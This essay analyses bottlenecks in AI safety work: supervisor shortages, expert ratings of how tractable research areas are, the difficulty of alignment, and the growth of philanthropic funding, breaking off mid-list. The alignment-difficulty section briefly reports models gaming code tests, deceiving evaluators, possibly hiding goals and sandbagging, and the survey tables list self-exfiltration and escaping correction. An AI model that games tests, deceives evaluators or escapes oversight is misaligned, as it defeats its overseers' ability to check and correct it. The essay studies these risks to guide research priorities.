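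The main finding is that technical organisations have too few senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more. A recruit who needs guidance therefore takes time from the people an organisation can least spare, so employers look for people who can choose their own research questions, work alone and contribute from the start.

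A bad hire also does more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers give most weight to having worked with the candidate, or to a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications. Fellowships have become a route into jobs partly because they produce this kind of evidence. Even so, some employers told MATS Research that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

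A few larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them. The leading AI companies need engineers to build safety research into their products, but they fill those posts largely from their existing staff. More fellowship graduates wouldn't help either group much.

MATS reports that it accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 cohort. If it lacked only willing mentors, it would not turn away nearly three in four. Perhaps it judged many of them too inexperienced, or couldn't afford to run more projects. Either way, analysts should not count everyone who offers to mentor as a supervisor.

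### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and extend an existing line of research. Connectors link theory to experiment and start new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but are most useful as managers and communicators who make other people more productive. The types are rough, and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

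MATS used the same types in its 2024 study, which drew on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of that year. The table compares what employers wanted then with what they wanted in late 2025.

| Type | Demand in 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | First choice of AI companies and the smallest safety organisations | Still strong, but employers expect to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years |
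| Connectors | Low, except for people with a strong record; somewhat higher in universities | Most technical organisations in the study expect them to become more valuable within two years |
| Amplifiers | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance |

The 2024 study began as a check on the common claim that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck, and found the claim only partly true. The claim held mostly for mid-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than original ideas. By late 2025, the central finding was a lack of senior supervisors. The change could be due to the large intake of juniors after the 2024 study, or to a different set of interviewees, since MATS didn't ask a fixed panel of employers the same questions each time.

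When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the author replied that MATS had not expressly checked. The author had the impression that the three types were still sound, but that the emphasis was shifting towards connectors because employers expect AI to take over much of the routine experimental work. The 2024 report offered little forecast to check, as its interviewees had disagreed about future needs. The newer prediction is easier to test. If it is right, by late 2027 job advertisements and hires at technical organisations should have clearly shifted towards people who can set a research agenda.

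Interviews with employers probably understate the need for connectors. A small safety organisation usually forms around one person's idea and then hires others to pursue it. One reader of the 2024 study said that asking such organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Someone who would start a new organisation does not fill an existing vacancy, so a survey of vacancies will never show that such people are scarce. MATS Research partly agrees, noting that people who set agendas may be worth more to the field than additional staff for existing agendas, regardless of what employers want today.

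### Roles outside research

The organisers of a residency for generalists, announced in April 2026, counted about seven fellowships for non-research roles such as running programmes, recruitment, communications and founding organisations. These fellowships had around 300 places that year, compared with 2,000 or more research fellows. The same organisers estimate that a few hundred people hold non-research jobs in the field and a few thousand do research. Training places are therefore split in roughly the same proportion as jobs, so the smaller number of non-research places does not by itself show neglect.

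Their description of applicants is better evidence of a shortage. Advertisements for research jobs attract dozens of qualified people, while advertisements for other roles often attract hundreds of applications but between zero and five people who meet the core requirements. Those requirements include commitment to the cause and a good knowledge of AI safety, so the shortage depends partly on whether the jobs need both. Zurek thinks this varies by role, since organisations can recruit finance and legal staff from outside the field, but someone running a research programme usually needs to know it.

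Zurek went further and wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, Zurek explained that such people exist but there is no obvious place to recruit them. Another commenter still found the claim astounding, given how many people organise for environmental, labour and religious movements, and suggested that employers might be looking in the wrong places. Either way, the problem is finding experienced people, and money and effort might solve it faster than training new ones would.

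Much less is known about the supply of policy talent. Zurek identified 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work and guessed that they produce a few hundred graduates a year. At least a few of the fellowships had unfilled places. The fullest public account of what governance employers want dates from 2023, and newer, unpublished information points to a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. National totals can also be misleading, because a job may require someone to live in Washington or Brussels, hold a particular citizenship or have a security clearance.

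Zurek found anecdotes but no systematic data on the supply of leaders and founders. A shortage of leaders is easy to miss because, when an organisation can't replace a departing director, one of its researchers may take over out of duty, which hides the vacancy. Zurek also knows of no incubator that has published evidence that good founders are scarce. A priority list would do better to give these roles a wide range than a precise score, which would present a guess as a measurement. The same applies to senior operations staff, for whom the evidence is mostly a handful of interviews.

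### Why do employers reject so many people if they need more?

Nick (February 2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* how a problem could be neglected when every job attracted hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. Nick also asked why the organisations hiring didn't create more jobs if they had money and the problems were so urgent.

Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave two reasons. Applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills or field knowledge that a role requires. And an organisation may be unable to manage more people, even if the problem it works on needs them, because a larger staff is difficult to coordinate.

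On this account, "we need more people" and "we reject nearly everyone" can both be true if the people needed require little supervision or can supervise others. The general appeal leaves out that condition, and many who respond don't meet it.

Nick objected that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally choose whoever can deliver soonest with the least help, so demanding a perfect fit may be a sign that talent is plentiful. During the pandemic, technology companies that urgently needed staff hired quickly and trained people who weren't quite ready. Nick also asked why, if management is the real limit, more money isn't going into middle managers and training.

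The comparison with technology companies is only partly fair because, as another commenter pointed out, an employer the size of Google can risk a bad hire far more easily than a team of eight can. But the question about managers is a good one. If a manager makes room for five or more researchers, funders should value an extra manager highly, and if people in the field believe managers are scarce, they should be spending heavily to find more. Zurek names several groups that help experienced professionals move into AI safety, but says the field has nothing for them on the scale of its university groups for students.

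Employers may also be creating part of the shortage. Alex Parry, another participant, argued that many organisations in effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, prefer candidates with a couple of years' experience inside the movement to those who have held much more responsible jobs outside it. If so, there are more potential supervisors than employers think, and changing the hiring criteria would be cheaper than training more supervisors.

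The limited evidence on the supply of talent points both ways. One hiring manager in the field regularly saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the job. Another organisation found that people with impressive operational experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. Employers could learn more by hiring some experienced outsiders and comparing them after a year with recruits from the usual programmes.

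The message was still mixed later in the year. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an appeal from 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez urged people to apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas 2026 because organisations couldn't find the right staff. Rodriguez also warned that employers want self-directed people who already understand the field, and that applicants might hear nothing back. Together, these points give a fair picture of the market, though a list of the roles that are hard to fill would help readers more.

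### Few sources, with a stake in the answer

The case for a shortage of supervisors is weaker than it looks because the main sources overlap. Zurek's review relies on the MATS interviews for its section on senior researchers, and Zurek acknowledges that the review depends heavily on a few prolific organisations, especially MATS. The interviews and the review are therefore not two independent confirmations. The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows also appears in the announcement of the generalist residency, but both figures probably come from a single estimate.

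Many of the people who supply the evidence also run training programmes. The residency's organisers called generalists the field's binding constraint in the same post that invited applications to their programme for generalists. MATS depends on donors who want to know that its graduates are needed. This makes its finding about supervisors somewhat more credible, because a programme that trains juniors gains little by reporting that employers can't absorb them. Its recommendations serve its interests better, since most are things that training programmes could do, such as longer assessments and standard references from mentors.

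Interviews about hiring also don't show how much one more supervisor would add across the field compared with ten juniors or a larger computing budget. Employers could bring us closer to an answer by publishing the number of juniors per supervisor, how long each kind of vacancy stays open, and how many candidates passed the final work test without getting an offer.

Fellowships could also help measure the supply of talent. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) offers model letters that direct rejected applicants to ways of building their skills, and Zurek suggests telling applicants when they met the standard and were rejected only for lack of places. If programmes recorded who these applicants were and counted each person once, the total would be the first direct estimate of how many capable juniors the field turns away.

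### When would more junior researchers not help?

The clearest sign would be that larger cohorts no longer produce more working researchers. Suppose a programme doubles from 100 to 200 fellows, but the number of people in research posts across the field rises by only five a year later. The extra training would then have mostly changed who gets the posts. Clay's data could support a test of this if someone added the dates of each cohort and later jobs, although it can't yet show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. A rise in the share of fellows who go from one fellowship to another would also suggest that people are waiting for openings.

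It also helps to track supervisors' own work. If a research lead takes on a fourth junior and the team finishes no more good research than before, the junior's work has only replaced what the lead would have done. Some juniors would still be worth training as future supervisors, but that doesn't show that the field can use them now.

Funded posts that stay empty even when a supervisor is available would be evidence that the field needs more juniors. The unfilled fellowship places that Zurek reports may be an example, and they are the best current reason to doubt that there are simply too many juniors. But these places may also be empty because supervision is scarce, if mentors refuse anyone who would need much of their time.

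A programme with empty places could find out whether it lacks supervision or qualified applicants by giving some of its mentors a paid research manager to share the supervision, then letting them choose again from the same applicants. If those mentors filled their empty places, supervision was the limit. If they still turned everyone down, the programme would need better-prepared applicants, which earlier training might supply.

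## Measuring how tractable the technical problems are

People estimate tractability in two ways, because they can't look it up as they could a budget or a headcount. Some ask experts how much progress more money or effort would bring in particular research areas. Others argue about how hard it is to align advanced AI at all, and infer from that how much extra work would help. The two methods can give different answers without either being wrong, because an area may be easy to advance and still contribute little to a solution.

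### What 53 experts said about 105 areas

The most detailed survey of experts is by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had published in the areas on their list, and 53 took part. Each respondent chose one or more of 20 categories that matched their expertise and then rated the areas in them. This produced 546 assessments, about five per area, but they were unevenly spread, and 29 of the 105 areas had too few to calculate a score.

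Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. The researchers multiplied the average ratings for the two statements to give each area a score out of 25.

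| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
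| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Practical work on forecasting, testing and monitoring ranked highest. Theoretical work ranked lowest, and research on how training algorithms reach a solution came last, scoring 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability.

The order within the top five means very little. Their tractability scores are only 0.11 apart, and when an area has four raters, a one-point change in one person's answer moves the average by 0.25. The score for the sixth area, detecting hidden abilities, has firmer support. Sixteen people rated this work, which includes detecting the abilities of models that deliberately underperform in tests. They gave it 4.25 for tractability and hardly disagreed (the variance was 0.20).

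Averages can also hide disagreement. Twelve people rated the tractability of building AI systems with formally verifiable safety. Their ratings averaged 3.33 on a five-point scale, but the variance was 2.97, out of a possible maximum of about 4. Some evidently thought $10 million would achieve a lot, and others thought it would achieve almost nothing. A funder who saw only the average would think the area was moderately tractable, though few of the raters may have held that view.

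The score also measures agreement rather than the amount of progress. Two areas can both score 4 because everyone agrees that the money would bring significant progress, even if it would bring ten times as much in one as in the other. The score can therefore sort areas into rough groups, but it can't provide the marginal values for the grid.

Respondents were also rating fields they worked in or knew well, and because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether people favoured their own work. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism about the field, but people who had picked a research topic they believed in would probably also give such ratings.

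### Why some important areas scored badly

The survey also picked out areas where importance was much higher than tractability.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
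| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's control | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Confidential computing (hardware that keeps weights and data secret while in use) | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) |
| Getting models to reveal what they know (eliciting latent knowledge) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
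| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |

Most of these are security engineering. Access control ranked 44th of the 76 scored areas despite having one of the highest importance ratings in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to save such areas for larger, later programmes rather than avoid them.

One reason for a low rating may be that $10 million is a small sum in an expensive field. Suppose two areas have logarithmic returns and are equally tractable, but one spends $5 million every two years and the other $100 million (both figures invented). An extra $10 million triples spending in the first area, which is about 1.6 doublings. It raises spending in the second by a tenth, or about 0.14 doublings, so it brings less than a tenth of the progress. The second area would therefore score far lower on the survey's question, even though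 doubling its spending would bring just as much progress as doubling the first's.

A low rating may also reflect a shortage of people. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, which collects important unsolved security problems, says the work mainly lacks people with security experience. The survey gives slight evidence of the same problem. Of the 31 respondents who favoured the leading areas, which were mostly tests for dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.

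A respondent's estimate of tractability may already reflect a shortage of talent. Someone who believes that nobody suitable is available to hire will say that $10 million would achieve little. That answer counts as low tractability, although the cause is a shortage of people. If an analyst then lowers the area's score again because talent is scarce, they count the same shortage twice.

A future survey could avoid this by asking each expert what $10 million would achieve in today's job market and what it would achieve if it came with ten qualified people. If the expert is much more optimistic about the second case, the area needs staff. If the expert is pessimistic about both, more of the same staff and money probably won't help.

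### A second panel, on AI security

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used a different measure of difficulty. The project was led by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the research institute RAND. Its researchers drew up a list of possible projects, and 14 experts at a workshop added to it and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts then scored the effort it would take, including organisational complexity and the need for coordination as well as money. Two researchers searched for existing efforts on each project. The formula was:

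Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last bracket divides the credit equally between the new project and those already under way. The workshop's importance ratings ran from 1 to 5, but the researchers converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
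|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier security testing | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

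The first four projects in the table were the four most important of the 68 on the list, but none came near the top for cost-effectiveness. Only the auditing protocols made the top ten on both measures by raw score. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) states that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

The two panels answered different questions but agreed that confidential computing is important but hard, so the difficulty more likely comes from the work itself than from one survey's wording. For other projects, the difficulty depends on who is acting. A government could start on a national deterrence strategy next month, but a charity couldn't adopt one however much money it had.

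The panels' scores suggest very different amounts of variation in tractability. In O'Brien's survey, the highest tractability score is less than twice the lowest. In the security agenda, dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the denominator of the cost-effectiveness formula, which is about 4 for the resource hub and about 2,000 for confidential computing. These ranges don't measure the real differences well, because the survey's five-point scale compresses them and the gaps in the agenda depend on how its scorers converted effort into numbers. An estimate of the researcher-years or dollars needed to reach a named milestone would be easier to check and compare.

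The resource hub's first place also depends on one rater. Its published average and spread imply that exactly one of the 12 raters gave it a 5, and without that rating its importance would be about 0.5 instead of 8.75. Irregular also has a commercial interest in some of the results, since it sells audits and security testing. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check the method and recommendations for bias.

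### What the MIT study can and can't say

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed a much larger panel of 272 experts. They answered questions in three rounds and saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds (the Delphi method). The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be by 2030 in two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

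The difference between the scenarios resembles a measure of tractability, but may not be one. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. The chance fell from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, or the pressure to release unsafe systems in a race, and from 18% to 11% for AI-driven centralisation of power.

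Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. A large fall may mean that the risk is tractable, that work to reduce it is already under way, or that it started high and had further to fall, and their design doesn't let them tell which. For instance, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both fell by about ten percentage points, which was a little under half of the original risk for dangerous capabilities and well over half for competitive dynamics. Measuring the fall as a share of the original risk makes competitive dynamics look more tractable, but it corrects only for the different starting points.

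The scenario also didn't specify a budget. The researchers kept its description short because they worried that a specific figure would anchor the answers, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Without a budget, nobody can calculate progress per dollar or per researcher.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, nevertheless presents several experts' comments as views on tractability. One expert said that centralisation of power is hard to reverse by technical means because the companies building AI are often best placed to profit from it. Such comments are probably more useful than the percentages because they describe the obstacles.

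A reader of the announcement, Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked whether the estimates would change much if they covered every source of these harms instead of AI alone. If they wouldn't, some of the risk may have little to do with AI, and AI safety work couldn't remove that part.

### How hard is the whole problem?

None of these panels asked whether progress in the areas they rated would together be enough to make AI safe. People who work on alignment disagree about that, so they set different priorities.

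Some people think the ordinary empirical work of building models, looking for failures, fixing them and measuring again will probably be enough. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. A few years earlier, it was unclear whether models would stay aligned under heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Models trained this way might have come to pursue goals of their own and hide them. Some early ones did behave badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the tests for code it wrote, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived evaluators. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that the overall trend is better, with more capable models also proving more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications.

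Neither essay treats the job as nearly finished. The second says that alignment is improving too slowly to match the higher stakes of more capable models. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, the news site Transformer quotes Leike as saying that a solvable problem still takes work to solve.

The main objection to the optimistic view is that companies correct the misbehaviour they can see, so models would look better on these measures whether or not the underlying problem was going away. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, accepts that most current models are fairly well aligned but holds that the hard part is still to come. On that view, today's successes are a poor guide to systems whose work people can no longer check.

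Anthropic's official position is that nobody knows how hard it will be to make very advanced AI safe. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes scenarios that run from optimistic, where existing techniques are nearly enough, through intermediate to pessimistic, where nobody can make such AI safe. *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a summary of the statement, explains that the company wants its research to cover the whole range. Methods for supervising models on hard tasks are meant for the intermediate scenarios. Interpretability is partly an attempt, unlikely to succeed, to help in the pessimistic ones, where the main aim would be to recognise that very advanced AI can't be made safe and produce evidence strong enough to persuade the rest of the world.

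Spreading effort like this is sensible when the scenarios call for different work, but it doesn't determine how much effort each should get. Anthropic gave no probabilities for the scenarios, and probabilities alone would not be enough, because even a likely scenario deserves little extra effort if that effort would barely change the outcome.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent many years on technical alignment, turned to policy and public communication in 2024 because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers train modern AI systems without designing their goals, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a system will do once it is powerful enough to escape correction. They also argue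 that a failure at that point would leave no second attempt. MIRI therefore wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI by international agreement.

Optimists reply that developers learn from each generation of models and apply the lessons to the next. MIRI expects those lessons to stop applying when they matter most. Results from weaker systems can't fully settle this disagreement, which helps explain why it has continued despite years of better-behaved models.

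Many people favour policy without sharing MIRI's view of technical research. An essay published by OpenAI says the company will keep looking for technical solutions and hold back further scaling if necessary, but also calls for broader intervention. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer. Greenblatt's reason is that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, which is a claim about tractability that treats technical work and policy as parts of the same effort.

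### If nobody knows the difficulty, what is more effort worth?

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt shows how to estimate the value of extra work without knowing how hard a problem is. The problem is all-or-nothing: effort pays off only once the total reaches a fixed difficulty D, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. With so little to go on, it is reasonable to treat each tenfold range of difficulty as about equally likely, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance that total effort z is enough is then:

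Chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose alignment will take between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, including work done by AI systems, and the world is on course to put in 10,000 before it needs the answer (all figures invented). The range spans four factors of ten, and the expected effort covers the first. If the answer is equally likely to fall in each, the chance of success is 25%. Doubling the effort to 20,000 raises it to about 32.5%. Because returns are logarithmic, doubling again to 40,000 adds the same 7.5 percentage points but takes twice as many extra researcher-years.

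*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses this model to illustrate a common mistake. Someone whose best guess is that alignment needs 15,000 researcher-years, and who expects the world to reach only 10,000, might conclude that the world will fail but that a push to 20,000 would be enough. They would then credit the push with the entire value of solving the problem. If their uncertainty actually spans four orders of magnitude, the push raises the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points.

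The same model shows what each view of alignment implies. The table adds a case where an international agreement allows enough time for 50 times as much work.

| View | Assumed difficulty (researcher-years) | Chance with 10,000 | Chance with 20,000 | Chance with 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary empirical work will suffice | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| Difficulty is unknown | 1,000 to 10 million | 25% | 33% | 67% |
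| Technical work won't succeed in time | 100,000 to 10 billion | 0% | 0% | 14% |

If the last row is right, doubling the number of researchers won't help unless there is also more time, which is roughly MIRI's case for putting policy first. But extra time raises the chance of success in every row, so an optimist could also support a delay. Whether a delay is worth pursuing depends on its downsides and on how likely governments are to agree to it, and the model includes neither.

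Optimism about difficulty can also make extra research look less valuable. If the problem took between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years to solve, the work already expected would be sure to solve it, and doubling that work would add nothing. Difficulty and tractability are therefore different quantities, and more effort is most valuable when the expected amount might or might not be enough.

Failure so far is also evidence of how hard a problem is. If the field has already put in 10,000 researcher-years without success, the easiest quarter of the original range is ruled out, and the next doubling of effort has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. If there was also a 20% chance at the outset that the problem was insoluble, those 10,000 researcher-years of failure should raise it to 25%, and the chance that the next doubling works drops back to about 7.5%.

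### When the logarithm misleads

The even spread describes ignorance about difficulty, so it stops being appropriate when people know something about it. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the model fits if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance of containing the answer. The middle row of the table is within that limit at 25%, but the top row exceeds it at 50%, so an optimist needs evidence for an even spread and can't justify it by ignorance.

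The model also fails when a project requires a known minimum amount of work. Suppose a project combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work. The first few doublings of effort achieve nothing on their own, and the chance of success may then rise quickly just past 1,000 units. Much of the security work that O'Brien's respondents rated as hard may be like this. For example, fitting out a data centre with new hardware has a minimum cost, and a funder who pays for a tenth of it shouldn't expect a tenth of the benefit.

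Sometimes we instead know the most work a problem could take, because a slow method is certain to solve it. If that method takes 100,000 units of work, returns may be roughly logarithmic while people look for a shortcut, but the last units before 100,000 are worth far more than the logarithmic formula implies.

A single threshold also oversimplifies research. Solving part of a problem may have some value, and effort that arrives too late has none. Researchers also choose between approaches rather than just adding hours to one. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this more directly, with an agent who has to brainstorm approaches. Progress on parts of a problem can mislead, since one sub-question may contain nearly all of the difficulty. Steady improvement in current models, for example, could come from the easier parts of alignment.

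For a whole research field, Cotton-Barratt again expects roughly logarithmic returns, because a field contains many separate problems of different difficulty. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* gives a reason to doubt this. If some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others, and people follow the best ones first, total progress may approach a ceiling. Returns would then be worse than logarithmic, although the two curves look alike over a wide range of effort. The essay also points out that assuming such variation nearly amounts to assuming diminishing returns from the start.

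Even with these limits, the model suggests a better survey question than whether $10 million would bring "significant" progress. An expert could give a low and a high estimate of the total work an area needs. If the work expected to be done lies well inside that range, the gain from doubling it is log 2 / log(high/low). A hundredfold range gives 15 percentage points and a millionfold range gives 5, so experts with very different degrees of uncertainty would differ by only a factor of three. They would disagree much more if one of them placed the whole range above the work the world is likely to do, and researchers could then ask that expert what makes the area so hard.

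## Measuring whether money is short

Money is easier to count than supervisors or good ideas, but people in AI safety have changed their minds twice in eleven years about whether it is short. In 2015 they thought the field had enough money and too few people. In 2023 they thought it was short of money, and by 2026 they thought it was short of people to give the money away. Total funding alone can't settle the question, because money is short only where good work needs funding and can't get it.

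### How the verdict changed

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that money was plentiful in AI safety. The charity's test was whether a paid worker with a given skill would bring much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary, and it thought this was true in AI safety. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had won large grants and might not find enough good people to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. The charity also knew of billionaires who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones.

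Open Philanthropy's $1 million is the best of this evidence because the funder had far more to give, reviewed actual proposals, and stopped there. It doesn't show how many people would have applied if the field had been known for having money. Some donors also held back because they doubted the research was tractable, so a lack of researchers doesn't explain all of the unspent money.

80,000 Hours, which later replaced "talent gaps" with shortages of particular skills, expected money to become still more plentiful over the next two to five years. But by July 2023 money had become short. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a grant, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that the change had happened within a month or two. The evidence was mostly word of mouth. Wentworth cited the Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall and a programme called Lightspeed Grants,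 which had received far more promising applications than it could pay for. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that in September 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund put its gap at $450,000 a month for the next six months, which is about what the fund spent on AI safety each month in 2022.

One explanation for the shortage in the comments on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late 2022. Its charitable fund had given freely and drawn many people into the field, and they stayed after the money was gone.

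Other commenters described cases where money was not short. Open Philanthropy staff had told one of them that they lacked grantmakers, not money. Another had heard of wealthy people offering money to AI safety professors who had no good way to spend it. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. A commenter who compared the two concluded that individuals and small projects were short of money and established organisations were not. That conclusion fits the evidence better than saying the whole field is or isn't short of money.

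Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, said in 2026 that staff time was its main constraint. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. 80,000 Hours warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to deploy.

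This diagnosis has somewhat better support than the earlier two. Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled its staff over roughly a year, and its annual grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. The team estimated that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If money had been the limit, extra staff would not have raised total grants, and if good projects had been the limit, the good done per dollar should have fallen. But the team was judging its own recent grants, most of which had not had time to succeed or fail.

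### What funders gave and what they expect to give

The fullest public count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grantmaking platform that also appears in it. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
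| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2 |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | 9 |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | 140 |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give through one another. Coefficient's $409 million comes from its public grant lists and includes a general fund for catastrophic risks, so it exceeds the $351 million above. The lists also omit some grants. Even so, giving has probably about tripled in a year.

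Little of that growth comes from new donors. Earlier in 2026, the compiler of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that every big funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Most of the AI money that people expect has not arrived yet.

### Pledges, locked shares and grants

The wave comes mainly from Anthropic stock and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. News reports tend to quote the largest figure available, so it helps to set out how close each sum is to being spent.

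| Money | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | Promised, for any cause |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, or about $75 billion | Planned |
| Anthropic employees' shares | Unknown | Many can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | More than $750 million | Approved in grant agreements |
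| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | Nearly $200 million | Paid out by late September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million | In preparation in June 2026; no list of grants by 1 November |

The value of the founders' pledge changes with Anthropic's share price. In March 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge is now worth three times as much, although the founders have promised nothing further. Nobody can force them to follow through, and they may fund other causes, such as malaria nets, instead of AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation also spends on curing diseases and supporting civil society, so even the $200 million it has paid out can't all be counted as AI safety spending.

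Only the bottom half of the table is relevant to whether money is short today. The top half is still relevant to current decisions, because an organisation that expects a rich donor in 2028 may want to hire managers now. Coefficient gives this as one of its reasons for expanding.

### A model of the wave

How much of this could reach AI safety, and how much could the field use? Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, built a scenario model to find out and stressed that it is not a forecast. In the base case it works as follows:

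1. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth $221.5 billion and the Anthropic founders' charitable pool $78.3 billion.
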